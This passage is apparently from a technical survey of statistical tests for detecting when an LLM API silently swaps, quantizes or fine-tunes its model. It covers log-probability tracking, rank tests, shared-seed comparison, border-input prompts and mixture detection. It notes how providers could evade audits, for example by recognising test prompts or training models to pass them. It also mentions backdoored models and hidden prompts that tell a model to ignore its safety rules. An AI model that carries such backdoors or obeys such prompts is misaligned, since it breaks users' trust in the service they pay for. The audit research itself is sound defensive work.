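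These averages include changes as drastic as removing every weight, but the tests differ more clearly on small changes. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning removed only 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra test needed about 6% and the kernel test 50%. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The kernel test can do better than it did in this comparison. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues extended TinyChange to nine models and smaller changes, and tried the text-based tests with other settings. At temperature zero, the kernel test reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. That narrows the gap in accuracy, but $67 is still hundreds of times $0.14.

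All three tests in the original comparison had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's restricted updates, which can only approximate full ones. The benchmark also uses the same very low learning rate, 0.000001, for both methods.

### What 189 endpoints showed

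The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, comparing each day's answers with the next day's. They set a much stricter threshold than in the laboratory. To count as a change, the score had to exceed 1.0, meaning that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

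They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. With such a high threshold, they would have missed most changes as small as those in TinyChange, so the true number may well be higher.

No provider confirmed a particular change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the 37 changes was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens on a Chutes endpoint changed but the probabilities stayed the same.

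The main obstacle to wider use is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the team reached returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and return stored log-probabilities for it. The method also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as one that makes the model end its answers sooner.

### When only the reference returns probabilities

A tester can still use log-probabilities if only the reference endpoint provides them. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sends each prompt once to a trusted endpoint that returns log-probabilities and many times to the endpoint under test, which needs to return only text. It then groups the returned texts into categories and compares the counts with the reference probabilities. On three DeepSeek endpoints that also returned log-probabilities, the distances estimated from text closely followed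 those calculated from the log-probabilities.

This greatly reduces the number of reference queries. The fingerprint audit described earlier stores 1,000 reference answers per prompt, and here a single query replaces them. It saves far fewer queries to the suspect endpoint. For a shift from 50% to 51%, knowing the reference probability only halves the number of new answers needed, compared with estimating it from an equally large sample.

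If the weights are public, a reference copy gives the probabilities of all tokens, not only the top 20. The extra probabilities can greatly increase an audit's power when answers are long. *API-TAIL* tested this with 200 answers of up to 400 tokens from an endpoint that sent one request in ten to an older Qwen model. The audit's power was 69% with the full vocabulary and 8% with only the top 20 tokens. For 30-token answers, using the full vocabulary made no difference.

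### One API answer and a hundred local ones

The rank-based uniformity test uses a local copy of the model to combine evidence from many different prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once each, and use the local copy to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

The tester uses the local model to rank the possible next tokens at each position in an answer. The most likely token has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The answer's score, called its log-rank, is the average of the natural logarithms of its tokens' ranks. For three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 4, it is $(0+0+1.39)/3$, or about 0.46. A higher log-rank means that the local model ranked the answer's tokens as less likely overall.

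The tester then computes the percentile of the API's answer among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random. If the API's answer scores higher than 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83. An API that serves the claimed model draws its answer from the same distribution as the local copy, so the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, however predictable its answers are, so the tester can pool the percentiles from all 100 prompts.

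The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the $n$ pooled percentiles are from an even spread:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(u_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $u_1$ is the smallest percentile, $u_2$ the next smallest, and so on. Suppose a substitute tends to choose less likely tokens, so that the chance of a percentile below $x$ is $x^2$ instead of $x$. Its median percentile is then 0.71. With 100 prompts, $\omega^2$ averages about 3.5, far above the 5% threshold of 0.46.

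Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank because it separated original from altered models better than four other scores, including the log-likelihood. Log-rank reduces each answer to one number, so the test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of log-ranks unchanged.

### Quantization, hidden prompts and fine-tuning

To summarise power, Zhu and colleagues vary the share of requests that go to the altered model from 0 to 100%, plot the power at each share, and report the area under the curve. This is not the ROC AUC. A test whose power stays at its 5% false-alarm rate has an area of about 0.05, and an area of 1 would require certain detection even when almost no requests go to the altered model.

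They compared their test with a string-kernel test that takes ten API answers to each of ten prompts. Both therefore used 100 API answers, with at most 30 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.5:

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, kernel test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
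| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The local copy clearly helped detect 4-bit Gemma but made little difference for 4-bit Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights with 100 queries.

Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect. The team tested three prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, using two models. The areas were 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the kernel test.

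The rank test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. This is consistent with the TinyChange results, because the learning rate was 100 times as high as in TinyChange and each step used 32 examples instead of one.

On real endpoints, the power was 96% for Nebius's Llama and 99% for Novita's, while running the same Llama model on a different GPU caused alarms 9% of the time. For Mistral on Hugging Face, the kernel test raised an alarm every time and the rank test did so 19% of the time. The API was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the kernel test raised an alarm 21% of the time.

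Stopping the test as soon as there is enough evidence can reduce the number of queries further. In *Betting against the simulator*, the tester chooses each prompt based on the results so far. The test detected altered versions of a small Qwen model after 23 to 50 queries with a scoring rule fitted in advance, and after 36 to 218 queries with rules learned during the audit.

### How the rank test's power depends on the model

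Zhu and colleagues also analyse how the number of prompts needed grows as the change gets smaller. They assume that the $k$-th most likely token at any position has a probability proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s > 1$. This is Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a text. A larger $s$ gives the top token more of the probability.

The first kind of change keeps the order of the tokens and shifts $s$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. When $s$ is close to 1, on the order of $(s-1)^2/\epsilon^2$ prompts are enough to detect it, which is another case of the square law. The second kind swaps the top token with one drawn at random from the distribution. A fixed number of prompts is enough to detect this change, because the drawn token usually ranks far below the top one.

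For large $s$, the analysis gives order $s^5/\epsilon^2$ for the shift and $2^s$ for the swap. Both figures are too low because the proof replaces a sum over ranks with an integral, which is accurate only for tokens far down the ranking. When $s$ is large, the model outputs something other than its top token with a probability of only about $2^{-s}$. By the Hellinger bound, detecting a small change in such a rare event takes at least order $2^s/\epsilon^2$ tokens, which exceeds $s^5/\epsilon^2$ once $s$ is large enough.

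The error for the swap comes from averaging squared distances over the possible swaps. If each prompt has its own random swap, only a fraction of about $2^{-s}$ of the prompts change. The Cramér–von Mises distance depends on the square of that fraction, so the rank test needs on the order of $4^s$ prompts.

Even where the formulas hold, they are a poor guide to planning an audit. They leave out constants and assume a single $s$, but real next-token distributions differ greatly from one position to the next.

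### Sharing the random numbers

Much of the difficulty in comparing texts comes from random sampling, but a tester who knows the random numbers can remove it. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

If the $g_i$ come from a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. A number called the seed determines all the $g_i$. If the API lets the user set the seed, a tester with a local copy can calculate which token the claimed model should have returned.

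In the earlier example of a shift from 50% to 51%, the old and new models return the same token 99% of the time if they use the same seed. Without serving noise, a single mismatch would prove a change, and 299 queries would give a 95% chance of seeing one. With a shared seed, this small shift is therefore as easy to detect as an entirely new answer that appears 1% of the time.

In practice, serving noise causes mismatches too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, therefore measure how large each mismatch is. In their Token-DiFR test, the score of a returned token $t^*$ is the amount by which the expected token $\hat{t}$ beats it:

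$$\delta = (z_{\hat t}+Tg_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+Tg_{t^*})$$

Rounding could easily have reversed the order of the two totals if they are 2.40 and 2.39, but almost certainly not if they are 2.40 and 0.50. The tester caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. The local model only has to process each returned text once, instead of writing 100 answers of its own.

### How many tokens a shared seed takes

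Karvonen and colleagues tested three models at temperature 1 with answers of up to 512 tokens. The hardest case was Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest servers used different kinds of GPU. The ROC AUC grew with the number of tokens as follows:

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
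| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache is the server's store of intermediate results for earlier tokens. A tester who wants fewer than 1% false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights and 10,000 for the 8-bit cache. The study drew its tokens at random from many answers, so a single 300-token answer may be less informative than the table suggests.

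The raised temperature is hard to detect because it changes fewer tokens than a different GPU does. About 99% of tokens still matched at temperature 1.1, compared with 97% when an honest server used an A100 GPU instead of the tester's H200. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect each of these changes.

Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest server out of the comparison. It ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software, and its answers differed from the reference about as much as answers generated with the 8-bit cache did. Accepting it as normal would have made the 8-bit cache much harder to detect.

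Token-DiFR reportedly needs a few thousand tokens to detect 8-bit weights. The rank test failed on some 8-bit models with up to 3,000 tokens (100 answers of 30 tokens each), but the two studies used different models and quantization methods, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the seed helps.

### If the provider doesn't share the seed

The test works only if the API accepts a seed and the tester knows the provider's sampling program. Otherwise, the tester can average the log-probabilities that the local model assigns to the returned tokens. Detecting quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as the seeded test. A provider can also defeat this method by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until the average matches the expected value.

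At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero.

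The number of tokens falls much further when the provider helps more. In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys several other schemes in which the provider supplies evidence of correct computation. The only test it covers that a customer can run alone is the string-kernel test of Gao and colleagues.

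### What each kind of access buys

These figures come from different models, changes and measures of success, so they don't rank the tests:

| Access | Test | Output from the API under test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from both sides | String kernel | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Median power 77.4% | Quantized or watermarked models, temperature 1, 5% false alarms, equally many reference answers |
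| Log-probabilities from both sides | Log-probability tracking | 10 answers of one token | Average ROC AUC 0.915 | 290 TinyChange versions of five models, 10 reference answers |
| Text and a local copy | Rank-based uniformity | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | Area under power curve 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit weights, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit | Three models, temperature 0.5, altered share from 0 to 100%, 5% false alarms, 10,000 local answers |
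| Text and a local copy | Adaptive betting test | 23–50 answers | Change detected | One small Qwen model, scoring rule fitted in advance, eight local answers per prompt |
| Text, a local copy and the seed | Token-DiFR | 300 tokens | ROC AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B, temperature 1, honest servers on different GPUs |
| Internal records from the provider and a local copy | Activation-DiFR | 2 tokens and their records | ROC AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider must compute and send the records |

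## Can a well-chosen prompt reveal a very small change in the weights?

A small change in the weights may move a model's logits by only a hundredth or so, which hardly affects the text on most prompts. Log-probabilities can reveal such a shift, but most endpoints return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues work out which prompts and temperatures make a small change easiest to detect from text alone. The best choice is a prompt on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, which they call a border input, sent at a temperature close to zero.

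### What limits every test on a prompt

Suppose a change moves the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $h$, a list of numbers that gives the proportions in which the individual weights move. The tester sends one prompt many times and looks only at the first token of each answer. The best possible test then depends on one signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h}{\tau^2}$$

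Here $\tau$ is the temperature (earlier written $T$). $J_z$ is a table of slopes that gives the change in each token's logit for a small change in each weight. Multiplying it by $h$ gives a shift $u_i$ for each token $i$, which is how far its logit moves per unit of distance. The vector $p$ contains the probabilities of the possible first tokens, and the matrix $\Sigma(p)$ turns the shifts into their variance across tokens:

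$$h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h = \sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2$$

If all the logits rise by the same amount, this variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. The variance is large if the change shifts the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts. Dividing by $\tau^2$ accounts for the softmax dividing every logit by the temperature, which magnifies a given shift at low temperatures.

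Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes and many answers, the miss rate of the best test approaches

$$\Pr\big(Z \le Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\text{SNR}(h)\big)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $n$ is the number of queries, and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate. For 5% false alarms and 95% power, $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\text{SNR}(h)$ has to be 3.29, so

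$$n \approx \frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2\,\text{SNR}^2(h)}$$

No test based on these first tokens can work with fewer queries, however it analyses them. But the tester can raise $\text{SNR}^2$, and so need fewer queries, by choosing a prompt on which likely tokens respond differently to the change and a temperature that magnifies the difference without making one token certain. The formula agrees with the earlier rule of about 1.4 divided by the squared Hellinger distance, because for small changes that squared distance is $\epsilon^2\,\text{SNR}^2/8$.

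The proof assumes that answers are independent and that the change shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of answers, $n$, grows. If the change stayed fixed, detecting it would become trivial as answers accumulated. The limit applies only to the first token of each answer, so a tester who reads longer answers might do better, a case Chauvin and colleagues leave open.

### The best temperature for two tokens

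Suppose only two tokens have any appreciable probability, and the change shifts the gap between their logits by $\Delta$. If one of them has probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{10.8\,\tau^2}{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}$$

At an exact tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so the number of queries is about $43\tau^2/\Delta^2$. Detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 433,000 queries at temperature 1 but about 4,300 at temperature 0.1. The earlier move from 50% to 51% corresponds to a shift of 0.04 at temperature 1, for which the formula again gives 27,000 queries.

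The saving stops growing once the temperature is far below $\Delta$. The changed model then returns the same token practically every time, and the approximation for small changes no longer applies. About five queries are enough if the tester knows which token to expect, because the unchanged model, in which the two tokens are tied, returns that token five times in a row with probability 1/32.

If there is already a gap $g$ between the two tokens, lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. It magnifies the shift, but it also makes the second token rarer. The signal is proportional to

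$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2} = \frac{1}{4\tau^2\cosh^2(g/2\tau)} = \frac{x^2}{g^2\cosh^2 x}, \qquad x = \frac{g}{2\tau}$$

This is largest where $x\tanh x = 1$, or $x \approx 1.20$, so the best temperature is about $0.42g$. At that temperature, the model returns the top token 92% of the time and the test takes about $25g^2/\Delta^2$ queries. At lower temperatures, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-g/\tau}$, much faster than $\tau^2$, so the signal vanishes.

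For a shift of 0.01, the numbers of queries are:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.42 | 76,000 | 246,000 |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 651,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.05 | 1,100 | 130 billion |

When the logits of the top two tokens differ by 1 and the temperature is 0.05, the second token appears only about once in 500 million answers. An ordinary prompt is therefore almost useless for detecting small shifts at very low temperatures.

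Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for any number of tokens. As the temperature goes to zero, $\text{SNR}^2$ also goes to zero if a single token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest, $\text{SNR}^2$ grows without limit, unless the change moves all the tied logits by the same amount. They call this a phase transition.

That condition holds for almost every direction $h$. The model's last layer has separate weights for each token, so a random weight change will almost certainly move the tied logits apart. But a provider's changes aren't random. Someone who knew the tester's prompts could deliberately choose a direction where the condition fails, by training the model to keep giving the same answers to those prompts.

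### Searching for ties

A tester with text-only access can't see the logits, but can look for prompts that give different answers when repeated at the lowest available temperature. This search is the first stage of Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the method that Chauvin and colleagues built on the theorem. The tester takes many very short prompts, usually a single token each, sends each one three times, and keeps any that produce different first tokens. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each prompt kept.

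Three tries reveal an even two-way tie three quarters of the time. If the model returns one token 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance of seeing both is only 27%, so the search is more likely to find nearly even splits. Chauvin and colleagues chose three tries by calculating the expected number of requests per border input found. If a fraction $f$ of prompts are even two-way ties, the expected number is $4/f$ with two tries and $4/f - 2/3$ with up to three. At $f = 1\%$, these are 400 and 399.3 requests, so the third try makes little difference. Allowing a fourth would raise the number to 456, and would lower it only if more than three quarters of prompts were ties.

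A slightly higher temperature makes the search easier, because prompts with small gaps then also give varying answers. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling the temperature halves the number of requests needed to find each border input, but each later check then takes four times as many queries. The tester searches once and checks many times, so the lower temperature is usually better.

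The team tried 20,000 short prompts on each of nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. At those rates, finding five takes about 250 to 2,900 requests. OLMo-2 7B began every answer with the same token, so the team used the second token instead.

### How far three answers go

Near temperature zero, the tied tokens are equally likely and the others almost never appear. The simplest form of B3IT therefore compares only which tokens occur in the reference sample and the new sample. It reports a change if a token occurs in only one of them.

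Suppose $k$ tokens tie, and the tester has $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones. If nothing has changed, a false alarm requires at least one sample to miss one of the $k$ tokens, so its probability is at most

$$k\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{n_1} + k\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{n_2}$$

Suppose the model has changed. Let $s_1$ be the share of the old top tokens that are still tied for the top, and $s_2$ the share of the new top tokens that were also tied for the top before. The test can miss the change only if every answer in both samples is one of the shared tokens, which has probability at most $s_1^{n_1}s_2^{n_2}$.

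The most common case in these experiments is a two- or three-way tie that collapses to one of its tokens. With a two-way tie, $s_1$ is one half and $s_2$ is 1, so with 50 reference answers the chance of missing the collapse is at most $2^{-50}$. False alarms are a bigger problem, because three answers from an unchanged two-way tie are all the same with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or one in four, and the test then wrongly reports a change.

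Using more prompts raises the false alarm rate if a mismatch on any one of them triggers an alarm, as in the published pseudocode. With five prompts, each with a two-way tie and three answers, the rate would be 76%. With a single prompt, it takes six answers to bring the rate below 5% for a two-way tie and 11 for an even three-way tie.

Chauvin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for telling a two-way tie from a collapse to one token. With $n$ answers from each side, any test's false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$, or 1/16 for three answers. The two-point argument from earlier gives a bound twice as high, $2^{-n}$, or 1/8 for three answers. A tester who knew which token would remain could reach 1/8 by reporting a change only if all three answers were that token. B3IT works without that information, so its two probabilities add up to 1/4.

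In the experiments, the team averaged the total variation distance between the new and reference answers over five prompts and compared it with a threshold, instead of using the any-mismatch rule. When the reference answers are evenly split between two tokens, three new answers give a distance of 1/2 if they are all the same and 1/6 if they aren't. A tester could, for instance, set the threshold so that at least four of the five prompts have to give three identical answers. If all five prompts are still evenly split, this happens by chance 1.6% of the time, and it always happens if all five ties have collapsed. If the change only moves each prompt from an even split to 90% for one token, the test detects it 59% of the time.

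### Results on altered models

The team tested B3IT on small changes using the extended TinyChange benchmark, whose nine models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They again simulated other users' traffic.

With five prompts and three answers to each, B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks at this setting would cost $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method, the string-kernel test at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67. Log-probability tracking was somewhat better than B3IT.

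B3IT distinguished models altered by a single step of fine-tuning from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.87, using 15 one-token answers. This is strong evidence that a well-chosen prompt can reveal very small changes, but a single check isn't reliable because the scores of changed and unchanged models still overlap a good deal.

Ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than 50 answers to one. This fits the theory, since the same change in the weights has a different effect on each prompt. It may move two tied logits almost equally on one prompt and by different amounts on another.

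### Why exact ties occur at all

If logits had unlimited precision, two of them would almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they saw to rounding and serving noise. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds numbers between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125, so a server that stores its logits this way will often give two tokens the same value.

At temperature zero, rounding alone may not make the answers vary, because many programs take the highest logit and would break an exact tie the same way every time. Serving noise can change which logit is highest, and the noise then takes the place of the temperature. Suppose two logits are tied on average and the gap between them varies from request to request with a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between requests, detecting a shift of $\Delta$ in the gap takes about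 $17\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ queries. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, that is 68 queries.

Noise that makes other tests harder can therefore help this one. But it also limits the test's sensitivity, because lowering the temperature further doesn't reduce the noise. If the noise changes, for example because the server is busier at some times of day, the balance between the two tokens could shift even though the weights are the same.

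A server that always computes the same logits for a given prompt might never give two different answers to it at temperature zero. The tester would then have to look for border inputs at a small positive temperature.

Commercial APIs also behave strangely at temperature zero. As the temperature falls, the number of requests needed to find a border input should approach its value at zero. On 93 endpoints, Chauvin found that the number approached a limit, but that the value at exactly zero was different. The team suspects that providers have hard-coded special behaviour for temperature zero, though Chauvin doesn't think this should produce such a jump and calls the result a mystery. Exact ties after rounding may explain part of it, because an API would choose randomly between tied tokens at a tiny positive temperature but might always take the first one at zero. Whatever the cause, a check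 at temperature zero may test different software from the part that handles ordinary requests.

### How common are border inputs on real endpoints?

In the final version of the study, the team searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. Using 1,000 one-token prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, the share was 76%, or 78% if they included endpoints that had to reason before answering. They found five border inputs, the number B3IT normally uses, on 66% to 69% of endpoints.

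These percentages are for fairly cheap models. The team excluded free endpoints and those whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens.

Reasoning models are harder to test this way because they write intermediate text before the answer. The team first tried an ordinary request, then one with reasoning switched off, and then reasoning budgets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 tokens. If reasoning could not be switched off, they used the first word of the reasoning as the test token and had to pay for the tokens after it. Two Amazon Bedrock endpoints, which serve OpenAI's gpt-oss models, hide the reasoning, so the user never sees the first token the model writes. The first visible word would be a poor substitute because it comes after a long text that may itself vary, and each sample uses many more tokens.

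The number of border inputs found seems to depend as much on how a provider serves a model as on the model itself. DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none in 6,000 requests, but four other companies' endpoints for that model gave at least two dozen each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 19 in 3,000 requests on Google's Vertex platform and none in 6,000 on its AI Studio platform.

If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint rise by a factor of 2.4 when both serve the same model, but only 1.07 when they serve different models. A tester therefore has to search each endpoint separately. B3IT is also much better suited to comparing an endpoint with its own past than with another provider's endpoint, because two honest providers with slightly different software can have different border inputs, and a test this sensitive would often flag them.

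### Twenty-three days of monitoring

The team had started live monitoring earlier, with a different set of 93 endpoints. They found at least one border input on 53 of these and sent three requests per prompt every day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for just as long. Eight endpoints met this criterion.

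This rule is strict, because an unchanged two-way tie gives an average distance of about 0.25 with three answers, and even a complete collapse to one of the old tokens gives only about 0.5. A distance that stays above 0.5 for days probably means that new tokens have appeared too. The rule filters out brief fluctuations, but it would also miss many of the small changes that B3IT can detect in the laboratory.

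Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms one of the eight changes, the switch from Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B. It dates the switch to January 29 and describes it as a same-lineage upgrade with compatible behaviour, although, judging by the models' names, the new one has twice as many parameters.

According to Together AI's *Deprecations* page, the company gives three days' notice before upgrading a model to one of "materially the same" lineage, then sends requests for the old name to the new model. A change of architecture, a large change in behaviour or a price increase of more than 10% is supposed to rule out a redirect. Users who want to keep the old model can rent a dedicated endpoint. The changelog shows that the company withdrew the 14-billion-parameter replacement from its shared service on February 25, less than four weeks after the redirect.

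Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on endpoints run by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have done something similar. That is plausible, but Together AI's changelog is only weak evidence of what other companies did. The causes of these two changes and the remaining five are unconfirmed, and could be changes to weights, software or settings.

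The confirmed case shows that B3IT works on a live endpoint at very low cost. But it is little evidence that B3IT can detect tiny changes, because a swap between two different models is easy to detect by other means. The evidence for tiny changes comes from TinyChange, where the team knew exactly what had changed.

### Building a sensitive prompt from known weights

A tester who has the original weights can design prompts instead of searching for them. In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary text and repeatedly adjust it to make the model's logits respond more strongly to changes in the weights. Measuring this response for every weight would take a lot of computation, so they use a shortcut based on the last layer. This layer multiplies a list of internal values by its weights to produce the logits. The larger those values are, the further a given change in the layer's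 weights moves the logits. They therefore adjust the prompt to make the values as large as possible, and argue that this also increases the response to changes in earlier layers.

In the formula for $\text{SNR}^2$, this method increases $J_z$, the response of the logits to a change in the weights. B3IT instead uses ties and low temperatures to increase $\Sigma(p)/\tau^2$, the effect of a given logit shift on the answers.

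For each prompt, Bai and colleagues record the original model's 50 most likely first tokens. They report tampering if the suspect model begins its answer with any other token. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, by backdoors (hidden triggers that make the model give a set wrong answer), or by 4-bit or 8-bit quantization. One query detected between 43% and 100% of the altered models, depending on the model and type of change. Five queries detected at least 99.2% in every case, including 8-bit quantization, which tests on ordinary text often missed with 100 or more answers.

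The rule gives no false alarms if the server draws only from the 50 recorded tokens. When the server drew from up to 100 tokens, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The drop is odd, because an unexpected token on any one of the five prompts triggers an alarm, so adding prompts should normally raise the rate. An honest provider might also trigger a false alarm if its software ranks a few tokens near the cutoff differently.

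Such prompts look like gibberish, so a provider could recognise them and send them to the original model. Bai and colleagues measured how unnatural the prompts were using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. Perplexity averaged about 20 for ordinary text and 5.6 million for the optimised prompts. Requiring the prompts to stay close to the original text reduced their perplexity to 66, but also lowered the detection rate to 28% with one prompt and 93% with five.

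The prompts also have to stay secret. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model to keep its original answers to half of the prompts, the detection rate for single prompts from that half fell to zero. The other half, which they hadn't used in training, still detected the change at a fairly high rate.

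## What if only a fraction of requests go to a different model?

A provider can also serve the promised model most of the time and send only some requests to another. Cai and colleagues note that the motive may be to save money or to relieve an overloaded server. The tester then has to detect a change that affects only a minority of the answers.

Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the promised model, $R$ that of the substitute, and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests that go to the substitute. If the provider picks those requests at random, each answer comes from the mixture

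$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

Subtracting $P$ from both sides gives $Q - P = \varepsilon(R-P)$. Every difference in probability shrinks by the factor $\varepsilon$, and so does the total variation distance:

$$TV(P,Q) = \varepsilon\, TV(P,R)$$

If the distance between the two models is 0.5 and the substitute handles a tenth of the requests, the tester has to detect a distance of 0.05. A substitute that handles every request but is only 0.05 away from the original produces the same distance. The tester therefore can't tell from the distance alone what fraction of requests went to the substitute, and needs answers from the substitute too to find out.

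### When one answer can give the substitute away

Suppose the substitute answers some prompt with a particular word 60% of the time, and the promised model never does. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, the word appears in 6% of answers. The chance that it never comes up in $n$ queries, $0.94^n$, drops below 5% at 49 queries.

If the promised model gives the same word 20% of the time, the substitute raises its frequency only from 20% to 24%. Detecting that with 5% false alarms and 95% power takes about 1,160 queries. For other shares and other habits of the promised model, the approximate numbers are:

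| Share going to the substitute | Promised model never gives the word | Gives it 1% of the time | Gives it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 24 | 140 |
| 10% | 50 | 110 | 1,160 |
| 1% | 500 | 3,900 | 109,000 |

If the promised model never uses the word, the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for any new answer. If it uses the word 20% of the time, the number grows almost as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The middle column shifts from the first pattern to the second as the share falls. At a share of 30%, a hundred queries return about 18 answers with the word from the substitute and fewer than one from the promised model, so a couple of such answers are good evidence. At a share of 1%, the substitute adds only 0.6 to the one that the promised model gives anyway.

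A telltale answer can reveal a switch in few queries, but the tester must first show that the promised model almost never gives that answer. If a single telltale answer in 50 queries is to raise the alarm, the promised model must give it less than 0.1% of the time to keep false alarms to 5%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 reference answers, none of them the telltale one. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same figure, and calculate that 1,000 reference answers support an audit of only 16 queries. A tester can instead wait for five telltale answers from the suspect endpoint and none from an equally large reference sample, which takes about 150 queries on each side.

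### Fixing the number of queries in advance

Few prompts have a single word in their answers that reveals the substitute model. IRIS, the audit that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a classifier to identify which answers do. Like the one-word tests described earlier, it uses prompts that call for random output, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100, eight digits, or sixteen zeros and ones.

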